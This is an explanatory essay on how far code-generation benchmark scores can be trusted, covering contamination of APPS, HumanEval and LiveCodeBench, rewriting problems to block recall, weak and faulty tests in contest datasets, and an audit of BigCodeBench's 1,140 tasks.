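Zhou and colleagues found none of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and none of LiveCodeBench's 511 original problems in StarCoder's training data. That data was collected between 2015 and 2022, before either benchmark existed, so the result provides almost no evidence about contamination in current models. No search of newer training data for BigCodeBench tasks seems to have been published, and the tasks have no release dates, so contamination of BigCodeBench remains largely untested.

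For APPS, the search found 108 leaked problems. The paper reports this as 10.8% of the benchmark but lists the benchmark's size as 10,000 problems, which would make the rate 1.08%. The higher figure would be correct if the researchers searched only 1,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder had a pass@1 4.9 times as high on the leaked problems as on the others. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the leaked problems may also have been easier.

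### Leakage that a search can miss

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a benchmark can influence a model: direct leakage, synthetic training data and model selection.

Direct leakage is hard to avoid because people often copy benchmarks. Every HumanEval prompt occurs at least 43 times on GitHub, and the median is 99. Companies may also train on conversations in which customers tested their models with benchmark problems. In one experiment, an unnamed commercial model produced the exact reference solutions to HumanEval problems even when the prompts were shortened until the task was no longer clear.

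One popular synthetic dataset contains about 110,000 exercises and solutions written by a language model. When Cohere trained its Command R model on this dataset, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on newly written problems didn't change. The exercises may include reworded HumanEval problems, or they may cover most of the short, simple tasks that anyone would think of.

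If developers train several versions of a model and release the one with the best HumanEval score, they favor a version that happens to suit that benchmark, even if none of its problems leaked into the training data. This kind of model selection isn't contamination in the strict sense, and searching the training data can't detect it.

Annotators with experience of programming contests wrote the 161 new problems, called Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), and the researchers checked that they weren't easy to find online. All 28 models did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval. GPT-4o fell from 90% to 63%, and Mistral Large from 92% to 50%. But the drops are poor evidence of contamination, because the annotators had to write problems that a strong model couldn't solve.

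The changes in ranking are more informative. Mistral Large led GPT-4 by 10 points on HumanEval and trailed it by 3 on LBPP, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone if the same problems are hard for both models. But each of these scores has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, and this reversal is one of the largest among many possible pairs. Matton and colleagues make a good case that HumanEval was a poor guide to the order of leading models, but a weaker one about which models had been trained on it.

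### APPS as training data

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep APPS problems out of the training data for their GPT-2 models, which they trained on 30 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They dropped every repository that matched any of 36 keywords, including names of contest sites, such as "leetcode", and general words, such as "solution" and "code". They also discarded code containing functions with the same names and parameters as the headers in many APPS problems. Standard-input problems usually have no header, so only the keyword filter could catch their solutions.

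GPT-Neo's developers trained it on the Pile, which includes code from GitHub, and nobody removed APPS problems from that data. GPT-3 may have seen some of the problems too. The only interview-level problem it solved was about an even-odd game between Mahmoud and Ehab, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that the model might have memorized the solution or guessed it.

The risk has grown since 2021, partly because APPS became popular as training data. Half of its problems are intended for training, so using them is legitimate, though it gives a model practice on the same kind of problem. But the public dataset also includes the test problems, along with solutions by human programmers. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari et al., 2025) leaves APPS out of its analysis of benchmark failures because the dataset's wide use in training made contamination likely. An APPS score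 for a recent model is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer can show that the test half stayed out of the training data.

#### Can falling scores rule out memorization?

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorization was unlikely to explain all of their models' performance, because the models did worse on harder problems. A model that had only memorized solutions should do equally well at every difficulty level.

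This argument assumes that easy and hard problems are equally common in the training data and equally easy to recall, and both assumptions are doubtful. More people solve easy problems and post their solutions, and those solutions tend to be shorter. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

A model with no programming skill could in fact produce scores like GPT-Neo's. Suppose its training data contains solutions to 40% of the introductory problems, 20% of the interview problems and 10% of the competition problems, and that it can reproduce 10%, 3% and 0.2% of those solutions. It would then solve

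- 40% × 10% = 4% of introductory problems
- 20% × 3% = 0.6% of interview problems
- 10% × 0.2% = 0.02% of competition problems.

GPT-Neo's actual scores were 3.9%, 0.57% and 0%. The example's numbers are invented, and GPT-Neo surely had some skill, but the example shows that lower scores on harder problems don't rule out memorization.

The GPT-2 results are better evidence of some real ability, because the researchers had filtered that model's training data. The larger GPT-2 model solved 13 introductory problems and 21 interview problems, while GPT-Neo solved 39 and 17. GPT-Neo's whole advantage was therefore on the introductory problems, where copies are probably most common. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo did better because it had more code in its training data, more parameters or a better design. Copies of APPS problems in its unfiltered data may also have helped.

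The Pile is public, so researchers could test for contamination directly by searching it for APPS solutions. They could then compare GPT-Neo's scores on problems of the same difficulty whose solutions do and don't appear there.

### Rewriting LiveCodeBench problems

*Test of Time* used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite the 400 problems in the first release of LiveCodeBench, which date from May 2023 to March 2024. The instructions were to keep the algorithm and difficulty but change the names, setting and test values. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. The strings "abc" and "acb" might become "XYZ" and "XZY", with the expected outputs changed to match.

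The researchers then tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on both versions of the problems. Both models did worse on original problems released after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. This drop was no longer clear on the rewritten problems.

One explanation is that the rewriting blocks recall. A model that has memorized a solution may recall it from the problem's exact wording, so new wording would remove the advantage on older problems. The other explanation is that the rewriting changes how clear or difficult the problems are. If the later originals were harder to understand and o4-mini explained them better, the drop would disappear even if neither model had memorized anything.

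The two explanations predict different scores. Suppose a model originally solves 50% of the older problems and 40% of the newer ones:

| | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 50% | 40% |
| Rewritten, if this only blocks recall | 40% | 40% |
| Rewritten, if this only makes the newer problems clearer | 50% | 50% |

The drop disappears in both cases, but which score changed can help tell them apart. A control model that had seen none of the problems would also help, because it should score the same on both versions if rewriting only blocks recall. Running the original solutions, with names and values adapted, on the new tests would show whether o4-mini had introduced errors.

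Blocked recall is a plausible explanation for GPT-4o, because Zhang and Stadie found a jump of about 9 points at its cutoff even after allowing for changes in the problems. GPT-4's drop on the originals must have had another cause if this was one of the versions trained before any LiveCodeBench problem appeared.

*Test of Time* also tests how models use their training data. For each of 40 scientific papers in the training data of the open model OLMo 2, the researchers made a fill-in-the-blank question from the paper's own words and had a language model write a reasoning problem about the paper. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced OLMo 2's answer to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning problems.

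This fits the idea that exact wording triggers recall, but the reasoning problem also requires working something out, whereas filling in a missing word requires remembering the text. The LiveCodeBench rewrites were much lighter and kept the task the same. Light rewording probably doesn't remove all the benefit of having seen a problem, since Olmo 3 gained about half as much from training on reworded MBPP problems as from training on exact copies.

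Another experiment in the paper suggests that rewriting can change difficulty. The researchers reworded multiple-choice questions about dated news events but left the answer options unchanged. Before the rewording, GPT-4 scored 1.0 point lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier events. Afterward, it scored 2.8 points higher. Blocking recall could close the original gap but wouldn't be expected to reverse it, although the reversal could also be noise.

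### Rewriting problems that a model has certainly seen

Rewriting problems is easier to judge as a test for contamination when researchers know what the model has memorized. In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) deliberately trained three small models on HumanEval or MBPP problems, then tested them on the originals and on rewritten versions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new versions in four steps. It first proposed scenarios, such as banking or health care, and then gave each input of the function a meaning within one of them. Next, it rewrote the problem to fit that scenario. Finally, it checked that the new text kept the original meaning and that the original solution still applied. If either check failed, the process started again. In one example, a request to split a string into words became a problem about a developer extracting keywords from social media posts, with the same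 reference solution.

The table shows, for two of the models, the share of problems each solved in at least one of three attempts. Each attempt at a rewritten problem used a different rewrite.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the benchmark | 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the benchmark | 88% | 24% |

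Rewriting the problems removed the whole benefit of contamination, which supports blocked recall as the explanation for the *Test of Time* result. But these were small models trained intensively on a few hundred problems, and the rewritten problems differed far more from the originals than o4-mini's versions did. A large model trained on a problem only once or twice among trillions of words might behave differently.

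The contaminated models also did worse on the rewritten problems than the same models without the extra training. The training may have damaged their general ability, or they may have mistaken rewritten problems for the originals and given the memorized answers. Either way, a contaminated model's score on rewritten problems isn't exactly what it would have scored without contamination.

Models that the researchers hadn't contaminated also scored lower on the rewritten problems. With three attempts, CodeLlama 13B fell from 48% to 37% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 72% to 64%. These models may well have seen the original problems in ordinary training, because HumanEval is so widely copied. The rewritten problems may also be harder to read. Chen, Pusarla and Ray noticed that some contained so much extra information that they could confuse the reader.

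Faulty rewrites probably explain little of the drop in scores. In a manual check, 95% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrites were consistent with the original problems, compared with 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the other 5% of Sonnet's rewrites were impossible to solve, a score of 48% would fall to about 46%.

Comparing many models partly solves this problem, because any general increase in difficulty affects all of them. The researchers plotted each model's score on the original problems against its score on the rewrites. Most models lay close to a straight line, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell outside the 95% band around it for both HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers suspect contamination, but a model that is unusually sensitive to wording could produce the same pattern. The result is therefore a good reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't prove that the model had seen the problems.

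Neither rewriting study used APPS or BigCodeBench. Rewriting would suit APPS, where the tests often depend only on input and output, but the new problems would have to keep the exact output format. BigCodeBench would be harder to rewrite because its tests may check details such as column names or chart titles, which a new setting could easily change.

Rewriting could also lose its value if developers start training on rewritten problems. Olmo 3 improved on MBPP problems after training on versions with different wording, so a model can benefit without training on the exact version used in the test. An exact match is unlikely, because Claude can produce about 2,500 versions of a problem, using 50 scenarios with 50 contexts each.

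## How reliable the tests are for contest problems

Contest problems are easier to grade automatically than most programming tasks. Each problem specifies the exact output format, so a script can check answers by comparing text. It also sets limits on the input, which define the cases a program has to handle. Thousands of contestants attempt the problems, which tends to expose unclear wording and wrong expected answers.

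The input limits also determine how fast a program must be. In the Codeforces problem "Backspace", a program must decide whether someone typing one string can produce another by pressing backspace in place of some letters. Each string can have 100,000 letters, and the time limit is two seconds. Comparing every letter of one string with every letter of the other could take 10 billion steps, which is far too slow, while a single pass through both takes about 200,000.

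Benchmarks lose some of these advantages when they copy a problem without the site's full tests. Wrong programs may then pass because there are too few tests, and slow programs may pass because the largest inputs are missing. Correct programs can fail if the grading script accepts only one of several valid outputs, such as "YES", "yes" and "Yes" in "Backspace".

### What the APPS check measured

Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-Neo's passes on the APPS problems that have two or three tests. These problems make up a third of the test set.

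| Tests per problem | Problems | Passes | Wrong programs among them | Share of passes that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 890 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 0.9% |
| Three | 765 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 0.1% |

The researchers reported the last column, which gives the chance that the tests accept a wrong GPT-Neo program. To interpret a score, readers need the column before it, which gives the chance that a passing program is wrong. The 67% in that column is based on only 12 passes, so its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 90%.

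GPT-Neo passed 56 problems, so these nine wrong programs make up 16% of its score. Without them, its score drops from 1.12% to 0.94%. Another 38 passes were not checked.

The 0.9% figure also depends on how bad GPT-Neo's wrong programs were. On average, the model passed only about a tenth of a problem's tests. A stronger model's wrong program often works on ordinary inputs and fails only in a rare case, so it is much more likely to pass two tests.

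### AlphaCode's check by hand

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) did a broader check while building AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest problems. For each benchmark, they randomly picked 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved and read one passing program for each. CodeContests is their own collection, with test problems from Codeforces.

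| Tests | Average per problem | Programs generated per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The APPS figure is based on 50 programs, so its 95% interval is about 45% to 74%. It also reflects the 10,000 tries per problem, and the share of passes that are wrong should be much lower for a strong model with one try.

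To add tests to CodeContests, the researchers made small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number or swapping two letters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had fewer than five hidden or added tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output. Part of the fall from 62% to 4% therefore comes from removing badly tested problems.

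The added tests did little to catch slow programs. In the last row of the table, 42% of the passing programs gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest. Catching such programs takes large inputs, which the researchers couldn't copy because Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters. Making small changes to short inputs didn't produce large ones either.

### Correct programs that CodeContests rejects

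The tests in CodeContests also reject some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports at least one such rejection for 35 of the 122 test problems that have Python solutions.

Some of these problems allow several outputs, but the tests accept only one. For others, the tests include added inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. Such inputs can remain even when 30 solutions agree, because all 30 may handle the zero in the same way while another correct program crashes.

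The figure of 35 out of 122 counts problems, so it doesn't show how many correct programs fail. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AutoCode*, using 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems. Half of the submissions were correct according to the official verdict. The CodeContests tests rejected 46.3% of the correct submissions and accepted 7.7% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that solved every problem would score about 54%. The CodeContests test set has 165 problems, so nearly all of the 7,538 must come from its training data, where Li and colleagues did not remove badly tested problems.

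Three newer sets of tests for the same problems rejected fewer correct submissions, between 26% and 32%, but accepted more wrong ones. The AutoCode system did better on both measures, rejecting 14.1% of correct submissions and accepting 3.7% of wrong ones. It uses a language model to write a validator, which discards illegal inputs, and a checker, which can accept any valid answer.

These results cast doubt on the assumption Hendrycks and colleagues made in their check of APPS, that there were no false negatives because the tests came from websites with many users. Even if a site's tests are sound, a copy of them can reject correct solutions if the site judges some outputs with a special program and the copy compares them with one stored answer.

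### Where LiveCodeBench's tests come from

For the 2024 version of LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues used AtCoder's own tests, including the hidden ones, which the site published at the time. LeetCode keeps its hidden tests private, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write short programs that generate test inputs.

The model wrote two kinds of generator. A random generator might produce 15 small inputs, 15 medium ones and 15 with up to 100,000 numbers. An adversarial generator produces inputs that could break a carelessly written program, such as a list of equal numbers or one that alternates large and small numbers. The researchers planned two random and four adversarial generators per problem. They checked the inputs by running correct human solutions on them, and kept at most 100, chosen at random. For some recent problems, they also added inputs on which a program had failed in LeetCode's own grader.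 LeetCode problems ended up with 19 tests on average.

A wrong program can pass if it fails only in cases that GPT-4 Turbo's tests don't cover, and a slow program can pass if it is slow only on inputs with an unusual structure. *ProBench* (2025) gives the example of a program that handles random trees quickly but can be very slow on a tree that degenerates into a single chain.

The reliability of the AtCoder tests has also become less certain. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AtCoder stopped publishing tests for new contests in December 2024. LiveCodeBench's problems run to April 2025, so the tests for the newest AtCoder problems presumably come from another source.

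### Why adding tests helps less and less

*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored models repeatedly, using more tests per problem each time. It has 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the ICPC, with an average of 32 tests per problem, released by the organizers. The researchers ran contestants' correct programs on these tests and dropped any problem whose tests rejected them.

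All the models' scores fell as the number of tests rose, including those of strong models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding tests can't raise a score, because a program has to pass every test, but the drop for strong models shows that their wrong programs often pass a small set of tests. The experiment can't measure how many wrong programs pass even the full set.

Random tests have a limit, because many of them check nearly the same thing. Ma and colleagues describe this with a formula from survey statistics. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes a given wrong program, and ρ the correlation between tests. Then n tests are worth only

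n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and the chance of exposing the program is about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.05, 20 tests expose 66% of wrong programs and 100 tests expose 83%. No number of tests exposes more than 88%.

On AtCoder problems, 100 random inputs per problem caught 83% of wrong human submissions. The researchers' own method caught about 94% with only 50 tests, because a language model designed them after studying correct and failed human programs.

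### Judging LiveCodeBench passes again

Ma and colleagues also took programs by language models that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. If a model passes the tests on half of the hard LeetCode problems and 40% of those passes are wrong, its true pass rate is 30%.

This is the most direct evidence that LiveCodeBench accepts wrong programs, but it applies only to LeetCode problems, whose tests come from generators. The percentages also depend on which models wrote the programs.

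For AtCoder, the researchers instead measured how well the tests catch wrong programs. They ran wrong human submissions to 101 recent problems from version 6 on up to 40 tests per problem. The tests caught 79% of these submissions, but they caught every one for only 20% of the problems. The second measure is very strict when a problem has about 40 known wrong submissions, because the tests fail it if they miss even one. Human mistakes are also more varied than models' mistakes, so the tests may catch a larger share of models' wrong programs.

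With stronger tests for the same 101 problems, the models' average pass@1 fell by about a tenth, for example from 50% to 45%. Two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking.

### Correct programs that LiveCodeBench rejects

In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) read models' answers to the 100 newest hard problems in version 6 and found faults that could make correct programs fail. One was a bug in LiveCodeBench's scoring code. To save time, programmers sometimes read input with the Python command `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`, which should return the next line each time. LiveCodeBench replaces Python's input with an imitation, in which the command returned the first line every time. A program that expected "5" and then a list of five numbers would get "5" twice.

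Of 5,425 programs, 371 used this command. The original scoring failed 86% of those 371 and 18% of the rest. The points a model lost therefore depended on its coding style. Claude Fable 5 never used the command, while the GPT-5.6 models used it often enough to lose about 8 points.

The other fault was in the expected answers. Jain and colleagues had meant to exclude problems with several valid answers, but four of the 100 had them. In three, any construction that achieves the best possible result is correct. The fourth has a decimal answer. The contest allows a small rounding error, but LiveCodeBench requires the same digits. LiveCodeBench's errata list eleven earlier problems with several valid answers.

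The table shows average scores with one program per problem, before and after the corrections:

| Model | Original scoring | Input bug fixed | Other valid answers also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.2% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.8% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.4% | 70.4% |

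The order stayed the same, but Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra shrank from 17.6 points to 9.6. The bug might also help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked below the older GPT-5 Mini in Vals AI's table, if Vals AI used the same scoring code.

Gao and colleagues reran only programs that had failed, so their corrections could raise scores but not lower them. The corrected scores may still include wrong programs that passed. Three of the four problems with several correct answers come from the contests that Ma and colleagues used. If the stronger tests compare outputs with a single stored answer, part of the drop in scores may come from correct programs that failed.

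### Submitting programs to the contest site

A benchmark can avoid copied tests by submitting programs to the original contest website. *CodeElo* (2025) does this with Codeforces, which has the complete tests and runs every program on its own machines, so time limits are equally strict for models and human contestants. For problems with several valid answers, Codeforces also has special judges, which are programs that check whether an output meets the requirements. Without such judges, benchmark builders often drop these problems, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) does.

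*LiveCodeBench Pro* relies on online judges too, because good tests are so hard to build. Official tests also have gaps, although *ProBench* presents online submission as a way to eliminate false positives. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an automated judge called ARBITER looked for inputs that would break programs with full marks from the USA Computing Olympiad. One program sorted cows into groups by strategy and then ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. ARBITER put all 200,000 cows in the same group, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time. Another program gave a wrong answer on an input that ARBITER constructed.

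## Why programs that call many libraries are harder to score

Researchers can check the tests for a contest problem against thousands of human submissions with known official verdicts. BigCodeBench has no comparable set of submissions, only one reference solution and a few unit tests per task, so there is little evidence of whether the tests accept other correct programs.

Correct programs can also differ more on library tasks. A contest program prints text in a format the problem specifies exactly, while a BigCodeBench function may return a chart, a table or a list of saved files. The test writer has to pick some properties of that result to check, and a correct program can fail if it handles one of them differently.

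### Plots and files

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces BigCodeBench task 1063, in which a function must return a chart as a matplotlib object. The function receives a grid of numbers, takes "the sum of rows", and runs a principal component analysis on the sums to find the directions in which they vary most. It then draws a bar for the share of the variation that the first direction explains.

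A test can check the chart by reading properties from the chart object, such as its title or the height and position of the bar. Comparing the chart with a stored picture wouldn't work, because correct charts can differ in color, size and font. Some of these properties can also vary among correct charts. The description gives the exact title but not the bar's position on the horizontal axis, so a test that required position 0 would reject a correct chart with the bar at position 1.

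A test can easily check the height of the bar, but doing so reveals almost nothing about the program. The sums form a single column of numbers, which can vary in only one direction, so that direction explains all of the variation and the correct bar has a height of 1 unless all the sums are equal. A function that skipped the analysis and drew a bar of height 1 would pass. "The sum of rows" could also mean adding up each row or adding the rows together, and checking the height can't show which the program did.

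Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, audited all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and described several faults. For example, Task 664 is to plot the monthly sales of several products, "highlighting variability with standard deviation shading". A programmer could shade a band around each product's line or one around the average of all the products. The tests accept only a band for each product, but the task description doesn't specify this.

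One model drew a single band and failed. Another drew a band for each product and also failed, because the test of the month marks on the horizontal axis had a separate fault. It counted a mark only if its position was stored as an integer, but matplotlib normally stores positions as decimals, so the test ignored a mark at 1.0. With matplotlib 3.8 or later on a Mac, this test rejects every valid program. Elasky and colleagues rewrote the description to ask for one band per product and changed the test to round the positions before checking them.

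Files cause similar trouble. The function in task 939 renames files by removing special characters, so "!!!.txt" becomes "txt". In one test, this gives three files the same name, and the function must return the list "txt", "txt", "txt" to pass. A folder can't hold three files with the same name, so a program that returns this list has either overwritten two of the files or reported the wrong names. Both models in the audit added something to each name to keep the files separate, and both failed the test. The repaired test requires three different names, each made up of letters and digits and containing "txt".

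### Choices that the description leaves open

In task 120, the function returns a series of random dates from a given range. According to the description, the length of the series "matches the number of days in the specified range", and the range includes both the start and end dates. January 1 to January 10 is therefore ten days, but the test subtracts one date from the other and requires nine. Both models returned ten dates and failed. Elasky and colleagues kept the test and rewrote the description to define the length as the difference between the dates.

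Other tasks leave out a setting that changes the result. Task 917 asks for a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical model, but doesn't specify the three numbers, called the model's order, that the user has to choose. Two programmers can therefore use the model correctly and get different forecasts, and some valid forecasts fail the tests.

Sometimes a prompt shows a requirement only through an example. The function in BigCodeBench's task 953 draws a bar chart for each name in a list and saves it as an image. The description doesn't mention replacing spaces with underscores in file names, so a model has to infer this from the example, where the chart called "Second Plot" is saved as "Second_Plot.png". In other tasks, the shorter Instruct prompt may leave out the example too.

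### Stand-in objects

Test writers often replace a slow or unreliable dependency, such as a website, with a stand-in called a mock. Python's `MagicMock` accepts almost any operation, so if a program reads a property that the test writer never set, it gets another mock instead of an error.

Suppose a function has to download a page and stop if the download fails. A programmer could write

```
response = requests.get(url)
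if response.status_code != 200:
    raise ValueError("download failed")
```

or

```
response = requests.get(url)
response.raise_for_status()
```

A program can check that a download succeeded by comparing the response's status code with 200 or by calling `raise_for_status()`, and both are normal. A real website returns 200 for a successful download. But the mock responses in the tests for tasks 211 and 215 have no status code set, according to a report on BigCodeBench's public issue tracker that Elasky and colleagues cite. With such a mock, `response.status_code` is another mock, which isn't equal to 200, so a program that compares the code stops with an error. A program that calls `raise_for_status()` continues, because calling it on the mock does nothing. A program with no check would also continue, so including a check can make a program fail the tests.

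A mock also has to replace the exact function that the program calls. If a test replaces `requests.get` but the program calls `requests.Session().get`, the program bypasses the mock and tries to contact the real website. Similarly, the function in task 953 must raise a particular error if it can't create a folder. A test could simulate this by replacing `os.makedirs`, Python's usual function for creating folders, with a mock that always fails, but a program that created the folder with a different function would bypass the mock.

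### Network access and randomness

Some BigCodeBench tests contact real websites. One test in task 1005 uses a web address that now returns a server error, so even a correct program fails. BigCodeBench's maintainers list known problems that include network requests that time out and tests that pass on some runs but fail on others. A score can therefore depend on when the evaluation is run and whether the sandbox has internet access.

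Random results are hard to test for a different reason. A test writer can set a seed, a starting value that makes a random number generator repeat the same sequence, but the test can then expect exact numbers only if the program draws them the same way as the reference solution. Python's `random` module and numpy have separate generators, so seeding one doesn't affect the other. Even with the same generator, a program that draws the x and y coordinates of each point in turn gets different points from one that draws all the x coordinates first.

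Without a fixed random seed, a correct program may fail by chance, and the risk grows with the number of tests because the program has to pass them all. If a task has six tests and each independently fails a correct program 2% of the time, the program fails the task about 11% of the time (1 − 0.98^6).

### Library versions and the evaluation environment

The faulty test in task 664 shows that whether a program passes can depend on which version of a library the evaluator has installed. Library developers rename functions, change default settings and remove old features. For example, pandas 2.0 removed the `append` method for tables, so a program that uses it works with version 1.5 and crashes with 2.0. A model has no information about which version the evaluator will use unless the prompt includes it.

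A program's score also depends on how the scoring code combines it with the tests. The description of task 258 refers to a constant called `DATA` that the function should read. The original test file uses `DATA` without defining it, so the tests could work only if the scoring code supplied it from somewhere else, such as the code at the top of the prompt. Otherwise, Python stops with an error. Both models failed the task. One followed the description, and the other defined `DATA` inside its function, where the tests couldn't find it. Elasky and colleagues fixed the task by adding the definition to the test file.

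While building a benchmark for repairing faulty programs, Choi and colleagues ran every BigCodeBench reference solution on its own tests. In their environment, 26 of the 1,140 solutions failed, so a model that reproduced every reference solution would have scored 97.7%. The failures could be due to different library versions, missing web pages or errors in the tests, and another team might get a different list of failures.

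Differences like these can make it impossible to compare models. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran four models on nine benchmarks, with varying instructions and feedback. They published a full comparison for eight of the benchmarks but withheld the one for BigCodeBench-Hard because the evaluation environment wasn't fully comparable across the models. They write that a valid comparison would require running every model again with the same system image, scoring code, library versions, time limits and division of tasks. Otherwise, differences in software could be mistaken for differences in the models' ability.

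### What 99% branch coverage leaves out

BigCodeBench's reported branch coverage of about 99% does not rule out most of these faults, because branch coverage measures how much of the reference solution the tests run, not how the tests score other programs.

Suppose a task asks for a function that reads a table of sales and returns the average price of each product. The reference solution might be

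```
import pandas as pd

def task_func(path):
    sales = pd.read_csv(path)
    return sales.groupby("product")["price"].mean().reset_index()
```

The function returns a table with two columns, "product" and "price". A test could call it on a small file and require exactly those column names. The function has no decision points, so this one test runs all of it.

Another programmer might end the last line with `.reset_index(name="average_price")` to give the column a clearer name. A third might leave out `reset_index()`, so the product names stay as row labels instead of becoming a column. All three programs calculate the same averages, but the test accepts only the reference solution.

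The test would also accept some wrong programs. If it checks only the column names, a function that returned each product's highest price instead of its average price would pass, and coverage would still be 100%.

To find faults in their tests, test writers need several correct programs by different people and some wrong ones. Contest sites collect both automatically. For BigCodeBench, someone has to produce the programs, and a person or a model then has to decide which are correct.

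### The audit of all 1,140 tasks

Elasky and colleagues wanted to use BigCodeBench for experiments in which models argue about whether a program is correct, and faulty tests had distorted their earlier results. In May 2026 they described a revised version, BigCodeBench+, which they made in five steps:

1. Models wrote programs for each task and argued about whether they were correct. The record of each argument included the programs and their test results.
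2. A language model read this record with the description, the tests and the reference solution. It judged whether the task was fair and listed any problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled most of the tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as backups.
3. If the model reported at least 85% confidence in its judgment, software closed the obvious cases automatically. It closed fair tasks without changes and tried out easy repairs on the others.
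4. Reviewers, including AI agents, examined the remaining tasks and passed ambiguous ones to people.
5. Software ran the repaired tests on the reference solution and kept a repair only if the solution passed.

The language models in the second step found problems in 646 tasks, or 57% of the benchmark. Many tasks had more than one problem:

| Problem | Number found | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous description | 552 | Rejects programs that follow another reasonable reading |
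| Faulty test | 358 | Rejects correct programs |
| Weak test | 243 | Accepts trivial or wrong programs |
| Wrong or contradictory description | 72 | Rejects programs that follow the description |
| Description that gives away the solution | 6 | Makes the task easier |

The audit classed 927 of these 1,231 problems as major, meaning they can change a verdict. The other 304 might confuse a reader but wouldn't affect the result. At most 304 of the flagged tasks can therefore have only minor problems, so at least 342 have a major one. If the classifications are right, between 30% and 57% of BigCodeBench's tasks can produce a wrong verdict.

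The final version changed more tasks than the models had flagged. Later reviewers found problems in 122 of the 494 tasks that the models had rated fair, mostly tests that accepted trivial programs. The audit revised 768 tasks in total and left 368 unchanged. It excluded the remaining four because each description had two reasonable readings that led to opposite verdicts, and a small change couldn't fix this.

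BigCodeBench+ revises two thirds of the tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with those on the original BigCodeBench. Even a small revision can change whether a program passes. For the January example in task 120, a careful reader of the old description would return ten dates, but the new description calls for nine.

### How far to trust the audit

Models did most of the flagging, and the audit provides little evidence of how often they were right. Elasky and colleagues compared the judgments on five tasks with those of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the judgments matched on all five. The 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 57% to 100%. Agreement between models also doesn't show that people would agree. The 85% confidence threshold came from the same check.

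The models may have flagged too many tasks. Before judging, they read arguments by models that had written or criticized a program, and a model whose program had failed could have attributed the failure to the tests. The audit also counted some ambiguities that wouldn't change any verdict, because it aimed for descriptions with only one reasonable reading.

To check the audit against outside evidence, the researchers compared its flags with the ten most-discussed bug reports on BigCodeBench's issue tracker. The audit had flagged nine of these tasks without using the reports. It missed task 211, where the mock has no status code. Flagging 57% of the tasks at random would catch five or six of the ten on average, and at least nine about 3% of the time. That chance rises to 12% if the tasks flagged by later reviewers count too. The nine matches are therefore moderate evidence that the audit can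 find real faults, but they don't show how many of its other flags were false alarms.

The audit also missed some faults at first. The later reviewers changed or excluded 126 (about a quarter) of the 494 tasks that the models had classified as fair. Most of the problems were weak tests, so the original count of 243 is probably too low.

In Choi and colleagues' environment, the reference solution failed the tests for only 26 tasks. Tests that rejected every program would reject the reference solution too, so most of the 358 faulty tests must reject only some correct programs or fail only in certain environments, unless they are false alarms.

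People have reportedly reached 97% on BigCodeBench, which also suggests that most of the flagged tasks don't reject ordinary correct programs. This evidence is weaker if those people could see the tests or ask what the description meant, because that help would have let them avoid many of the problems.

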